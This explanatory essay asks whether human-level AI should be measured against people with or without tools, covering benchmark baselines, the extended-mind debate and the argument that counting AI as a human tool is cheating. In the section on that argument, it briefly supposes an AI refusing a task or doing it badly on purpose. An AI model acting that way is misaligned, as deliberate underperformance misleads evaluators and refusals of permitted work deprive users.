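# Should human-level intelligence be measured against people with tools or people without them?

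## The question and the possible baselines

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do roughly what people can do. Researchers, companies and forecasters use the idea to measure progress in AI, which requires comparing a machine's performance with people's. But people rarely work without tools. They write things down, use calculators, look things up, run software and, increasingly, ask an AI. Anyone who says that an AI has reached human level therefore has to decide which tools the people in the comparison may use.

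In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from June 2024, Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, remarked that calculators already beat people at addition. Fridman, the host, asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be compared with "raw human intelligence" or with humans plus tools, since people make tools and become more intelligent with them. Yampolskiy said he usually pictures a "human with a paper and a pencil", without the internet or another AI to help. Fridman then asked whether human-level intelligence could include the tools that humans create. Yampolskiy replied that people also create AI, so one could at any point add superintelligence, an AI far better than any person, to the human side, which he said "seems like cheating".

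Fridman proposed counting only "fully controllable tools". On this view, an AI no longer counts on the human side of the comparison once it stops being a tool and starts making its own decisions. Yampolskiy called a person with such tools "a hybrid of some kind" and agreed that they increase what people can do.

Yampolskiy draws the line by the kind of aid, while Fridman draws it by who controls the aid. A tool is controllable in Fridman's sense if it does what its user directs and pursues no goals of its own. A search engine easily meets that standard, and perhaps much present-day AI does too, but both go beyond the paper and pencil that Yampolskiy allows.

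### What the terms mean

*Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, defines human-level AI as AI that "can reproduce everything a human can do, approximately". AGI usually means an AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to 1997, when Mark Gubrud applied it to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain" and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. This early definition was already ambiguous about tools, because it refers both to the brain, which has none, and to work that people usually do with tools.

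Some writers define AGI as more than human-level intelligence. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) reserves the term for a system that can learn anything learnable, including things no human could learn. By that definition, human-level AI is not AGI. More commonly, AGI means AI that matches people, and the dispute over tools is mostly about this weaker sense.

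A human baseline is human performance, under stated conditions, used for comparison with an AI's. In the method Burnell and colleagues describe, a large sample of people does the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, answer format and access to external tools. The researchers then calculate what percentage of the people the AI outperforms. Changing the conditions changes that percentage, even if the AI stays the same.

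### Seven baselines

| What the people may use | What the aid adds | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing; all the work happens in the head | Unaided baseline |
| Pencil and paper | A place to keep intermediate results | Pencil-and-paper baseline |
| Calculator and books | Computation and facts | Human-plus-tools baseline |
| The internet and ordinary software | Search, and procedures that other people have programmed | Human-plus-tools baseline |
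| Narrow AI, such as a chess engine or a translation program | Skilled performance in one domain | Human-plus-tools baseline, at its outer edge |
| A general AI assistant | Often the whole task | Human-plus-AI baseline |
| A whole organisation | Other people, with their knowledge and their own aids | No settled term |

The order roughly follows how much of a task the aid can do by itself. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) consider this for each tool that examiners have allowed in tests. A book can supply facts and a calculator can compute, but neither finishes a well-designed task alone, whereas an AI assistant often does. The organisation fits the order least well, because it adds people as well as devices.

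The baselines in the middle of the table also change over time. The SAT, the American university entrance test, did not permit calculators until 1994, as Peh and colleagues note, and many search engines now show an AI-written answer above their links. "Ordinary software" therefore covers different tools in 2026 than it did in 2016. One remedy is a dated baseline, which permits only the tools available in a named year.

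### One multiplication, seven ways

Yampolskiy's 2021 paper opens with a story in which a technology company announces an AI and invites you to try it. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number, and it fails at both. Its makers explain that it can't do these things because it is a human-level AI, and most people can't do them either.

Whether the excuse works depends on the baseline. People without tools have to do the whole calculation in their heads. They can split 913 into 900 and 13, work out 317 × 900 = 285,300, remember that number while working out 317 × 13 = 4,121, and add the two to get 289,421. None of the steps is hard, but most people can't keep the first result in mind while working out the second. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, makes the same point with ten-digit numbers, which require more working memory than people have.

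Writing the intermediate results on paper removes only that obstacle. The usual school method, called columnar multiplication in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026), produces one row for each digit of 913: 951, 3,170 and 285,300. The person still has to work out nine single-digit products, carry the tens and add up the rows, but most adults who finished school should manage this in a few minutes. The makers' excuse therefore holds only for the unaided baseline. The imaginary AI is below human level at arithmetic when measured against people with pencil and paper, the baseline Yampolskiy named to Fridman three years later.

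With a calculator, the person does no arithmetic, except perhaps to check the answer roughly against 300 × 900 = 270,000. The person must still recognize that the problem calls for multiplication and enter the correct numbers. Peh and colleagues write that a calculator "computes but does not decide what to compute". A book of tables does less, since its reader must know which entries to look up and how to combine them.

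The internet and a spreadsheet add almost nothing for this one sum, but they would matter if there were ten thousand sums or if someone first had to find the two numbers. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) similarly notes that an abacus, a calculator and a computer can all deliver the same result but differ greatly in how much direct human involvement they need. An answer of 289,421 therefore doesn't show how much of the work the person did.

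A narrow AI might read a sum from a photograph and solve it. The person would still have to recognise that the page contains a sum worth solving, but would then only have to point the camera at it.

Suppose instead that the multiplication is part of a question about the cost of 317 seats at £913 each, with some irrelevant details. A general AI assistant can pick out the numbers, choose the operation and write the reply. The person may only have to copy the question in and the answer out, and Peh and colleagues warn that a test score obtained this way measures the AI. They also show that tasks can leave the person more to do, although a single multiplication cannot. They designed their own examination so that copying would fail, and in grading tests one plain copier in 155 reached the passing standard.

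An organisation asked to calculate 317 × 913 would give the sum to one clerk and have a second check it, which adds little except reliability. This was a normal way to do arithmetic until computers replaced what the roboticist Hans Moravec called "human calculators". One person can't design an airliner, so an organisation is the only human baseline for that task. Yampolskiy allowed for an even larger baseline. He wrote that an AI combining the abilities of existing systems would on average outperform any one person across all possible problems, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole seen as a single agent".

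### The AI has tools too

The discussion so far has considered aids only for people, but AI developers also equip their products. It helps to distinguish the model, which is the trained network alone, from the system, which is the model together with its software, its tools and its developer's written instructions.

A model can be tested on the multiplication in something like the bare-headed condition. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small language models without tools, giving them little more than the two numbers, a multiplication sign and an equals sign. Replies were capped at ten tokens (short chunks of text), which left no space for working. On 3,000 randomly chosen products of two three-digit numbers, one of the better models, Qwen3.5-2B, got 26.5% right, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 2.6%. Qwen's wrong answers across the whole set of problems were off by 1.1%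 on average, which for 289,421 would be an error of about 3,200. These models are too small for their scores to indicate how leading models would do, but the results show what a network may do with a multiplication when it has to answer at once.

A model's equivalent of paper is written reasoning. The intermediate steps it writes before its answer serve as external working memory, according to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026). Its equivalent of a calculator is a code tool. The model translates the question into a short program, and an interpreter runs it and does the arithmetic exactly. The model still has to translate the question correctly, much as a person has to press the right keys. It also has to call the tool when it needs one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a test of this, in which a model can use or ignore a calculator on problems ranging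 from 20 + 20 to products of numbers in the billions and beyond.

The line between the unaided and pencil-and-paper conditions is harder to draw for machines than for people. A sheet of paper is clearly outside the person who writes on it, but it is much less clear whether a model's written steps are an aid or just the way it thinks.

Comparisons between people and AI systems are misleading when the two sides are allowed different tools. It is not very informative that a person without tools loses to a system with a code interpreter, or that a person with a calculator beats Qwen3.5-2B without one. This mismatch is a practical worry because, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) were designed for models without tools, while current models work with code interpreters and search engines.

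Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system because developers often do not disclose how their products work internally, the parts may not separate cleanly, and a bare model's score would not show how the product performs in use. They accept that this can be awkward, and compare it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a test is meant to measure memory for historical events and the system can search the web, the score reflects searching. At a minimum, they want the people in a human baseline to have the same tools as the AI, a rule this report calls tool parity. Parity makes a comparison fairer but does not settle whether to allow tools, since the rule is met whether both sides have a calculator or neither does.

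### Which people, how much time and what cost

The choice of which people to measure against often gets mixed up with the choice of tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at a "well-educated adult". Much AI research uses whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students and collaborators, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) concludes that claims of human level depend on the benchmark and the sample. Yampolskiy told Fridman in 2024 that AI systems were already smarter than the average person across common tasks, but not smarter than elite individuals in certain domains. Both claims could be true with the tools held constant. The best performers can be very far from the average, like the savants Yampolskiy mentioned who multiply twenty-digit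 numbers in their heads.

The other choice is how much time and money to allow. An ordinary person with paper and a free afternoon could also multiply two twenty-digit numbers, by working out 400 single-digit products. Extra time can therefore make up for less talent and, up to a point, for a worse tool. Published baselines often don't specify a time limit. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks for AI that handles images and text. Of the 49 that give a human baseline, only one states a time limit for the participants. For AI, the corresponding question is cost. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can reproduce a person's work at any cost, even ten billion dollars a year, from AI that can do so for what a person would charge. AI that is much more expensive than a person may matter a great deal for safety but have hardly any effect on the labour market.

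### What depends on the choice

Each aid given to the human can raise the AGI threshold, the level of performance that a given definition requires for AGI. Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists, because one compares AI with a person who has a pencil and the other with a person who has a laptop. If the laptop runs a general AI assistant, the threshold rises whenever the assistant improves, which is the basis of Yampolskiy's complaint about cheating.

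The choice also affects safety testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology. It requires developers who use a human baseline to state how much time the participants had and what resources they could use, such as the internet or biological design tools. If the participants lack time or equipment, their scores will be artificially low, and the developer may overstate the model's risk.

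## Philosophical arguments: do tools belong to the intelligence being measured?

Fridman remarked that people become more intelligent with the tools they make. Some philosophers go further and hold that certain tools are literally parts of the minds that use them. If they are right, taking away someone's notebook before a test is like taking away some of their memory, and the unaided baseline measures only part of that person's mind. The best-known argument for this view is *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998).

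### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers's first example is Tetris, a video game in which the player fits falling shapes into slots. The player can imagine turning a shape or press a button that turns it on the screen. By the measurements they cite, a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to select it. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, so pressing it is partly a way of thinking. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's work counts as part of the player's thinking, they see no good reason why the button's should not. The implant's location inside the skull can't by itself justify treating the two differently, because whether location matters is the point in dispute.

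Under the general rule that philosophers call the parity principle, part of the world belongs to a cognitive process if it does a job that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in someone's head. Clark and Chalmers mention long multiplication with pen and paper as an example. On their view, the written steps for 317 × 913 are part of the person's calculating as well as a record of it.

Clark and Chalmers also argue that beliefs can be partly stored outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers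 say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They reject the alternative that Otto only believes that the notebook contains the address, because they think it needlessly complicates every explanation of his behaviour. They also imagine a twin of Otto with an identical brain, whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the two men apparently have different beliefs although nothing in their heads differs.

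Not every notebook would qualify. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he reads there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They consider the first three criteria crucial but are unsure about the fourth, since a person might acquire beliefs without noticing. Occasional interruptions in access don't disqualify the notebook. Otto can't consult it in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps either.

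### A calculator, a search engine and a chatbot

The conditions fit the baselines of the previous section unevenly.

| Condition | Calculator on a phone | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes, for sums | For many people | For some people |
| Easy access | Yes | Yes, with a connection | Yes, with a connection |
| Automatic acceptance | Usually | For simple facts | Not by a careful user |
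| Earlier acceptance of the content | Hardly applies, since the result is new | Rarely | Only for the user's own stored notes |

The calculator has the strongest case for counting as part of its user's cognition. In 1998 people didn't usually carry one, so Clark and Chalmers had to ask what would follow if everyone always did. The philosopher Gertler takes their argument to imply that a calculator may be part of its owner's cognitive processing if she keeps it clipped to her and uses it consistently. Phones have since made it ordinary to carry a calculator. The fourth condition was meant for stored beliefs, and a calculator mostly produces new results, so the parity principle is a better test for it. By that principle, multiplying on a phone is cognitive because multiplying in the head plainly is.

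Clark and Chalmers thought the internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts", except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many people now fit that description, at least when looking up everyday facts such as a shop's opening hours. The fourth condition is still a problem, because a woman can hardly have believed all along what is on a web page she has never seen. Searching usually gives her a new belief, whereas Otto looks up an old one in his notebook. Her own saved files are a better candidate for extended belief, as Clark and Chalmers noted.

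Chatbots do not easily meet the third condition, automatic trust. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that Otto does not check his notebook, whereas a sensible user checks a chatbot because it can be confidently wrong. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used chatbot is "consulted, not extended". Oddly, the same reasoning implies that a gullible user comes closer to having an extended mind than a careful one does. They prefer the term "AI extenders", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, which covers aids that extend a person's abilities without requiring automatic trust. Their conclusion depends on how reliable chatbots are. If chatbots seldom erred, users would have less reason to check them, and chatbots could meet the third condition.

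Chatbots may not fit a test built around notebooks. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) suggest in *Transforming Agency* that people working closely with language models can develop "midtended" agency, which is closer to the forming of intentions than anything earlier tools offered. For example, a writer might accept a suggested sentence and then find that it is what she meant to say, which doesn't happen with a notebook or a calculator.

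These verdicts don't match either of the lines drawn in the Fridman interview. Yampolskiy drew the line at paper and pencil, but a phone calculator passes the parity test as easily as paper does. A search engine meets Fridman's standard of control but mostly fails Clark and Chalmers's standard of trust, reliance and access. They also allow that a spouse, who is not a tool, might hold some of a person's beliefs if the couple is unusually interdependent. Anyone who wants to exclude AI from the human side because it makes its own decisions will need a different argument from theirs.

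### Being coupled to a mind and being part of one

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa have objected since 2001 that the whole argument rests on a mistaken inference. It goes from the fact that Otto and his notebook are coupled, meaning that each affects the other, to the conclusion that the notebook is part of his mind. But things can affect a process without being part of it. In their caricature of the argument, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also propose a test for what is cognitive, which is whether it has meaning without people having agreed on what it means. Thoughts do, they say, but the ink marks in a notebook do not.

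Clark replies to the pencil example that a single neuron doesn't think either, yet nobody concludes that neurons lie outside the mind. He thinks something belongs to a mind if it contributes in the right way to a larger system that thinks, and the conditions on Otto's notebook are meant to specify that way. To answer the objection that the notebook's meaning is borrowed, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store exact pictures of pages they have seen, which they read and interpret later. The pictures depend on convention for their meaning just as ink on a page does, but most of us would count them as part of the Martians' memory. This seems a fair reply to the claim that every part of a mind must have meaning of its own. Adams and Aizawa can still say that the system as a whole needs some meaning of its own, which Otto's brain supplies.

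Robert Rupert's 2004 objection is harder to dismiss because it accepts that people depend heavily on notebooks, calculators and written language. Rupert denies only that these are parts of cognition, rather than things cognition uses. This position is known as embedded cognition, and according to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, it differs from the extended mind only in denying that parts of the environment are literally parts of the agent's mind. Rupert adds that human memory has features that notebooks lack. For example, people remember words better if they produced them themselves. A science of memory that covered both people and notebooks would explain less about either.

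One reply is that the argument doesn't depend on tools resembling the brain. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark on hybrid processes whose inner and outer parts are "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". Paper is useful in multiplication because it keeps figures that working memory would lose. Clark has also moved some way towards Rupert's view. In a passage reproduced in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, he describes cognition as "organism centered even when it is not organism bound", meaning that the brain remains the most active part and recruits the rest.

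After that concession, it is hard to find an experiment for which the two sides would predict different results. Both expect Otto to reach the museum with his notebook and to get lost without it. Biempica (2026), in *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, similarly complains that the theory has had difficulty separating true components of cognition from background conditions that only affect it. So in a comparison between people and AI, the dispute affects how a score is described but not the score itself. If Otto scores 90% on a test of addresses with his notebook open, Clark can call this a measure of Otto's memory, while Rupert would call it a measure of how well Otto uses a notebook.

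### Clark's question about language models

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether an AI could have an extended mind. They built a program named Digital Andy that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They cut 58 of Clark's publications, almost 980,000 words, into passages and converted each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar lists. When a user asks a question, an app converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds them to the prompt for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Like Otto, the model relies on an outside store for information that its own network lacks.

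The resemblance was imperfect. Without the store and with ordinary instructions, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark on the Germanic origins of the name. But when Smart and colleagues told it to answer as Andy Clark, it identified Otto correctly, still without the store. The network evidently already contained some of what the store supplied. Smart and colleagues don't think this defeats the comparison. Many people can work out 777 × 999 in their heads, but when they use paper, the paper is still part of the calculation.

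The other difference bothered Smart and colleagues more. Otto opens his own notebook, whereas the app decides when to search and gives the model the results. They therefore conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, although they note in a footnote that this is Smart's view and that the three of them don't all agree on it. Newer systems that decide for themselves when to search or run a calculation avoid this problem. Smart and colleagues ask whether the theory of the extended mind should then include machines or apply only to living things.

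Smart and colleagues' comparison of brains with networks also supports applying the same rule about tools to people and models. Critics had mocked an earlier model, GPT-3, for failing at simple algebra with large numbers and advised people to use a phone app instead. Smart and colleagues answer that a person who uses the app is also relying on something outside the brain, and that a brain without tools may do little better than a network without them. If the app counts towards what the person can do, a calculator that the model calls should count towards what the model can do.

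### The case from culture

Another argument for including tools starts from history and needs no theory of where minds end. *From computers to cultivation* argues that writing and other parts of material culture "augment and ratchet up the power of our evolved brains", and its example is again the multiplication of very large numbers on paper. Krakauer applies this point to AI testing, arguing that researchers who want to compare benchmark results with human reasoning should test the humans with their characteristic tools. Krakauer likens denying a tool-using model its tools to forbidding a literate person to write during an intelligence test.

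The historical premise is that mathematics, writing, science and institutions arose after the human brain had stopped changing much, so the gains of the last 50,000 years came from accumulated tools. Krakauer dates most of what makes people cognitively distinctive, including language, to after the Paleolithic, which ended about 12,000 years ago. Including language is doubtful, since people were almost certainly speaking long before then. The premise is convincing for writing and mathematics, which are enough to support the argument.

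Krakauer also makes a statistical argument, based on the single general factor psychologists use to summarise how people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. Krakauer calculated a similar factor for AI models on five benchmarks. It accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to growing specialisation and suggests that models were handing procedural work to tools. But each period contained only seven models, and developers were changing the networks' design at the same time. The benchmarks were also built for models without tools, so their scores are poor evidence of what tools contributed, and the argument from history is stronger.

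Even so, it sets no cutoff for which tools count. They could range from writing, which is several thousand years old, to the web, which is about 35. Krakauer adds that people's tools now include language models. From a similar premise, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend counting AI among the tools that people control. Unless someone sets a cutoff date for the "characteristic" tools, Yampolskiy's complaint about cheating applies again.

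### Brains or tools

*Tool use and intelligence* records a 2017 debate between two researchers on the long-term risks of AI about how much of human success to credit to tools. The debate began with the claim that intelligence is people's only advantage over lions. Tobias Baumann, who published the exchange, disagreed. He argued that people beat lions with weapons, which came out of thousands of years of cultural evolution, and that a lone human without technology rules the Earth no more than a lion does.

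Lukas Gloor replied that "intelligence" was being used for both the difference in innate cognitive algorithms between creatures and what that difference yields after a lifetime of learning and practice with tools. A lion given the same weapons could not use them, so the tools alone can't explain the result. Gloor thinks there is a threshold of innate ability above which a creature can benefit from culture, and that richer surroundings then magnify small differences. Even a superintelligence would probably have achieved nothing special in the Stone Age, because it would have run out of electricity. Gloor also doubts that chimpanzees would get very far if society devoted itself to educating them.

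Baumann answered that the tools were made for humans. Billions of people, past and present, have made each of us more powerful by building things and passing on knowledge, and nobody has done this for lions. Baumann would reserve "intelligence" for innate ability and call the capacity to achieve goals "power". He conceded that much of the disagreement was about words.

In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, Magnus Vinding, whose views the other two had been discussing, objects to the division between intelligence and tools, arguing that it is "tools all the way down". He counts hands, vocal cords, an upright walk and a brain that can absorb culture as tools. The brain, he argues, is necessary for almost everything people want to do but sufficient for almost none of it. He also rejects the claim that he considers innate differences unimportant. He writes that they matter in many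 contexts but lie along many dimensions, and that a mathematical genius such as John von Neumann might have been poorly suited to taking over the world.

The examples of the lion and the unarmed human show that the brain is necessary but not enough. Achievement depends on brain and tools together, so asking which contributed more is like asking whether a rectangle owes its area to its length or its width. But one can hold either fixed and vary the other. Giving everyone in a contest the same laptop shows differences between the users, while comparing equally able people with and without laptops shows what the laptop adds.

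Gloor's distinction doesn't quite match the one between the unaided baseline and the human-plus-tools baseline. An adult without equipment still has years of schooling, number words and perhaps the imagined abacus that some people trained in mental arithmetic use. An unaided test therefore measures innate ability together with everything the person has learned from their culture, so very few tests of adults isolate Gloor's first kind of intelligence.

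Baumann's point about who the tools were made for also complicates tool parity. An AI can read Wikipedia, but Baumann doubted that it could easily access unwritten knowledge or use tools that require a body. A person and an AI may therefore be allowed the same tools without being equally able to use them.

### Could a person with pencil and paper do anything?

Another argument is about what people could achieve with tools in principle, rather than what they have achieved so far. It suggests that allowing pencil and paper gives people far more capability than Yampolskiy intended. Alan Turing wrote in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who submits to strict discipline is "in effect a universal machine". A universal machine can carry out any procedure that any computer can, given the instructions and enough time and storage. The person needs no insight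 to do this, because each step consists of reading a rule, making or rubbing out marks, and going on to the next rule.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can come to understand anything that can be understood. People can use computers, as they have long used paper, to make up for their brains' limited speed and memory. If Deutsch is right, a more advanced mind could think faster or hold more in memory than people with computers, but it could not grasp any explanation that was beyond them.

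In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) takes the opposite side, arguing that people fall short of the paper's strict definition of AGI because there are things "computer-unaided humans" can't learn to do efficiently. These include estimating a face from a voice recording, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and telling from a retinal image whether someone smokes. Narrow AI could already do such things in 2020, and Yampolskiy thinks a simple calculator would not help people much with them.

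About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and neighbouring fibres carry signals from neighbouring points in the scene. The AI researcher Yann LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting the nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres into a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is certain that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy, because the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying related signals.

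A person with a computer could solve much of this problem. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to be similarly bright, so a program could compare the fibres over many scenes, work out which ones carry neighbouring points and restore the picture. The same method would work with pencil and paper in principle, but a million fibres make about 500 billion pairs, and comparing each pair once, at ten seconds a pair, would take about 158,000 years. Researchers also used computers to produce the password and retina results, so those results are beyond people only if people have to work without computers.

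Time matters in the same way in the most important case here, a person carrying out an AI's calculations by hand. A language model produces its reply one token, or piece of a word, at a time. Each token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter (a number the network has learned). A small model with one billion parameters therefore needs about 2 billion operations per token. At ten seconds per operation, a person would need about 630 years without sleep to produce one token. Ten seconds is reasonable only if the numbers have been rounded to one or two digits. With three-digit numbers and two minutes per multiplication, the multiplications alone would take about 3,800 years.

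Yampolskiy proposed testing whether a task is beyond people by estimating how fast an average person works and checking whether they could finish it in 120 years, a very optimistic lifespan. In this case, at ten seconds per operation, a person would complete about 380 million operations in 120 years, less than a fifth of the number needed to produce the first token. To finish in that time, they would have to complete one operation every 1.9 seconds, day and night, from birth.

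Turing and Yampolskiy can both be right, because Turing left time and paper unlimited, while Yampolskiy asks what people can learn efficiently. If the comparison sets no time limit, a person with pencil and paper can match any AI that runs on a computer, because a sufficiently patient person could work through its program. No AI could then exceed human level. Yampolskiy called this result cheating when someone reached it by giving the human an AI. The person working through a language model's program could also spend centuries multiplying numbers without understanding the question, the answer or the language they are in.

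Adding people would shorten the calculation, because much of a network's arithmetic splits into independent sums. About 230,000 people working around the clock could in theory produce the token in a day, if passing the papers around took no time. A computer does it in a fraction of a second. Deutsch's universality describes something a person could do in a lifetime only if that person has a computer, and then it is no longer a claim about the pencil-and-paper baseline.

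### What a theory of mind can decide

A good theory of the extended mind would establish whether Otto's notebook is part of Otto. The answer could matter a great deal to him, since Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. But it would not determine whether an examiner should let him bring the notebook. A doctor tracking Otto's disease will ask him to leave it outside, even if the doctor fully agrees with Clark and Chalmers. A friend waiting for Otto at the museum only needs to know whether he has it with him.

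Clark and Chalmers's view is compatible with measuring people either with or without tools. They concede that the portable resources of the brain and body, which they call the "Naked Mind", are of interest in their own right. Rupert's followers can likewise study what people do with notebooks while denying that notebooks are part of the mind. Universality doesn't settle the choice either, because what people could do with unlimited time doesn't determine how long they should get on a benchmark.

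Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that conceptual work cannot remove the choice of standard, because intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Defining human-level AI therefore partly means deciding which abilities are worth having and whose performance should set the standard, a single person's or a whole society's. They also doubt that the best standard for assessing risk has to be the best one for measuring progress. A psychologist studying working memory has reason to take away even a pencil, while an investigator worried about an AI-assisted attack has reason to compare the AI with people who have a search engine, because real attackers have one.

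## Does counting AI as a tool make the comparison a cheat?

An attacker with a search engine usually has a chatbot too, so a realistic human baseline may have to include one. Yampolskiy objected that one could then add even superintelligence to the human side. He didn't explain why that would be cheating, but the argument is easy to make precise.

### The charge as an argument

Suppose a person may use the AI under test, A, on any task and hand in its answer unchanged. The person can then always score at least as well as A. If s(t) is A's score on task t, and h(t) is the best score a person can get on that task with A's help, then h(t) ≥ s(t) for every task, so A can tie with this human baseline but never beat it.

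However good A is, it can't beat a person who is allowed to use it. If A multiplies 317 by 913 correctly, the person can copy the answer and tie. If A gets it wrong, the person either copies the mistake and ties, or works it out on paper and wins. The same would be true of an AI that could design a fusion reactor overnight. We learn nothing about an AI from a contest it can't win, so the complaint about cheating is reasonable.

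The argument relies on three premises, however:

1. Handing the task to A costs nothing.
2. The person knows when to hand it over.
3. A obeys, meaning that it works as well for the person as it would alone.

Handing questions to A usually takes time, because someone has to pass on each question and copy out the answer. Suppose 600 short questions arrive one at a time and A needs a tenth of a second for each. A finishes in a minute. A person who takes ten seconds to relay each question needs 100 minutes and loses badly on any test that counts time. If the person may paste in all 600 at once, the delay shrinks to a few seconds and the two nearly tie again. In general, A can win by no more than what the person loses in handing over the work, and that loss depends partly on how the examiner sets up the work.

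A person who copies every answer from the AI is guaranteed to tie with it without knowing when to hand over, but adds nothing. The premise that people know when to hand over matters for those who sometimes trust their own judgement instead, and they have almost no guarantee of doing well. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers two or more parties who each estimate the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Each party is calibrated, so nine in ten of the cases to which it gives 90% really are yes. A fixed rule then turns the estimates into one answer, for example by averaging them or by following whoever is more confident. Peng and colleagues proved that if such a rule never does worse than the least accurate party, it must in effect always follow the same party, except that it may follow another party who is completely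 certain.

Letting whoever is more confident decide is a sensible rule, but it can fail, as in an invented example where a doctor and an AI each judge 35 scans for a disease.

| Scans | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Disease present? | Joint answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | Yes | Yes (right) |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | No | Yes (wrong) |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | No | Yes (wrong) |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Yes | No (wrong) |

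The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Each gives a 90% chance of disease to 30 scans, of which 27 show it, and a 40% chance to five, of which two do. Each alone would be right about 30 scans, but together they are right about only 27. Whenever they disagree, the less confident one is right, and neither could discover this from their own record.

People can do better if they use past cases to learn where the AI tends to go wrong, or if they overrule it only when they are certain. But these conditions make the premise demanding. According to a review that Peng and colleagues cite, most studies of people working with AI don't find that the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

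The person can lose outright if A refuses the task or does it badly on purpose. AI companies already train chatbots to refuse some requests, so a person using a public chatbot may do worse on certain tasks than the same network would without that training.

A can therefore win if any of the premises fails. But it may win only because relaying the questions took too long or because A would not help, and neither reason has much to do with whether A is more able than people.

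### A bar that rises with every new model

The second part of the charge concerns change over time. If people always get the latest AI, every advance in AI raises the bar that AI was supposed to clear. Suppose a person without AI scores 60 on some test, and a person with AI hands in whichever answers are better, their own or the AI's. The AI's lead over the person is in brackets.

| Year | Newest AI | Person with the newest AI | Person with last year's AI | Person with the tools of year 1 |
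|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 60 (−5) | 60 (−5) | 60 (−5) |
| 2 | 70 | 70 (0) | 60 (+10) | 60 (+10) |
| 3 | 90 | 90 (0) | 70 (+20) | 60 (+30) |
| 4 | 90 | 90 (0) | 90 (0) | 60 (+30) |

In year 3 the AI improves by 20 points, and so does the person with the newest AI. A compromise is to give people last year's AI, but then the AI's lead disappears in year 4 even though the AI is as good as before, because this comparison measures how fast AI is improving rather than how good it is. Only a comparison with the fixed baseline shows the whole advance.

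The bar can also rise without anyone using AI in a test. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor consider the definition of AGI as AI that can do every economically valuable task. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines don't yet do, so the list of valuable tasks changes. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the goalpost of AGI will keep moving away. Their point is that people may still have work even if AI one day does everything people do now, and they don't present the shift as a trick. But under this definition, an AI that could do every job that existed in 2025 might still fall short of AGI in 2040.

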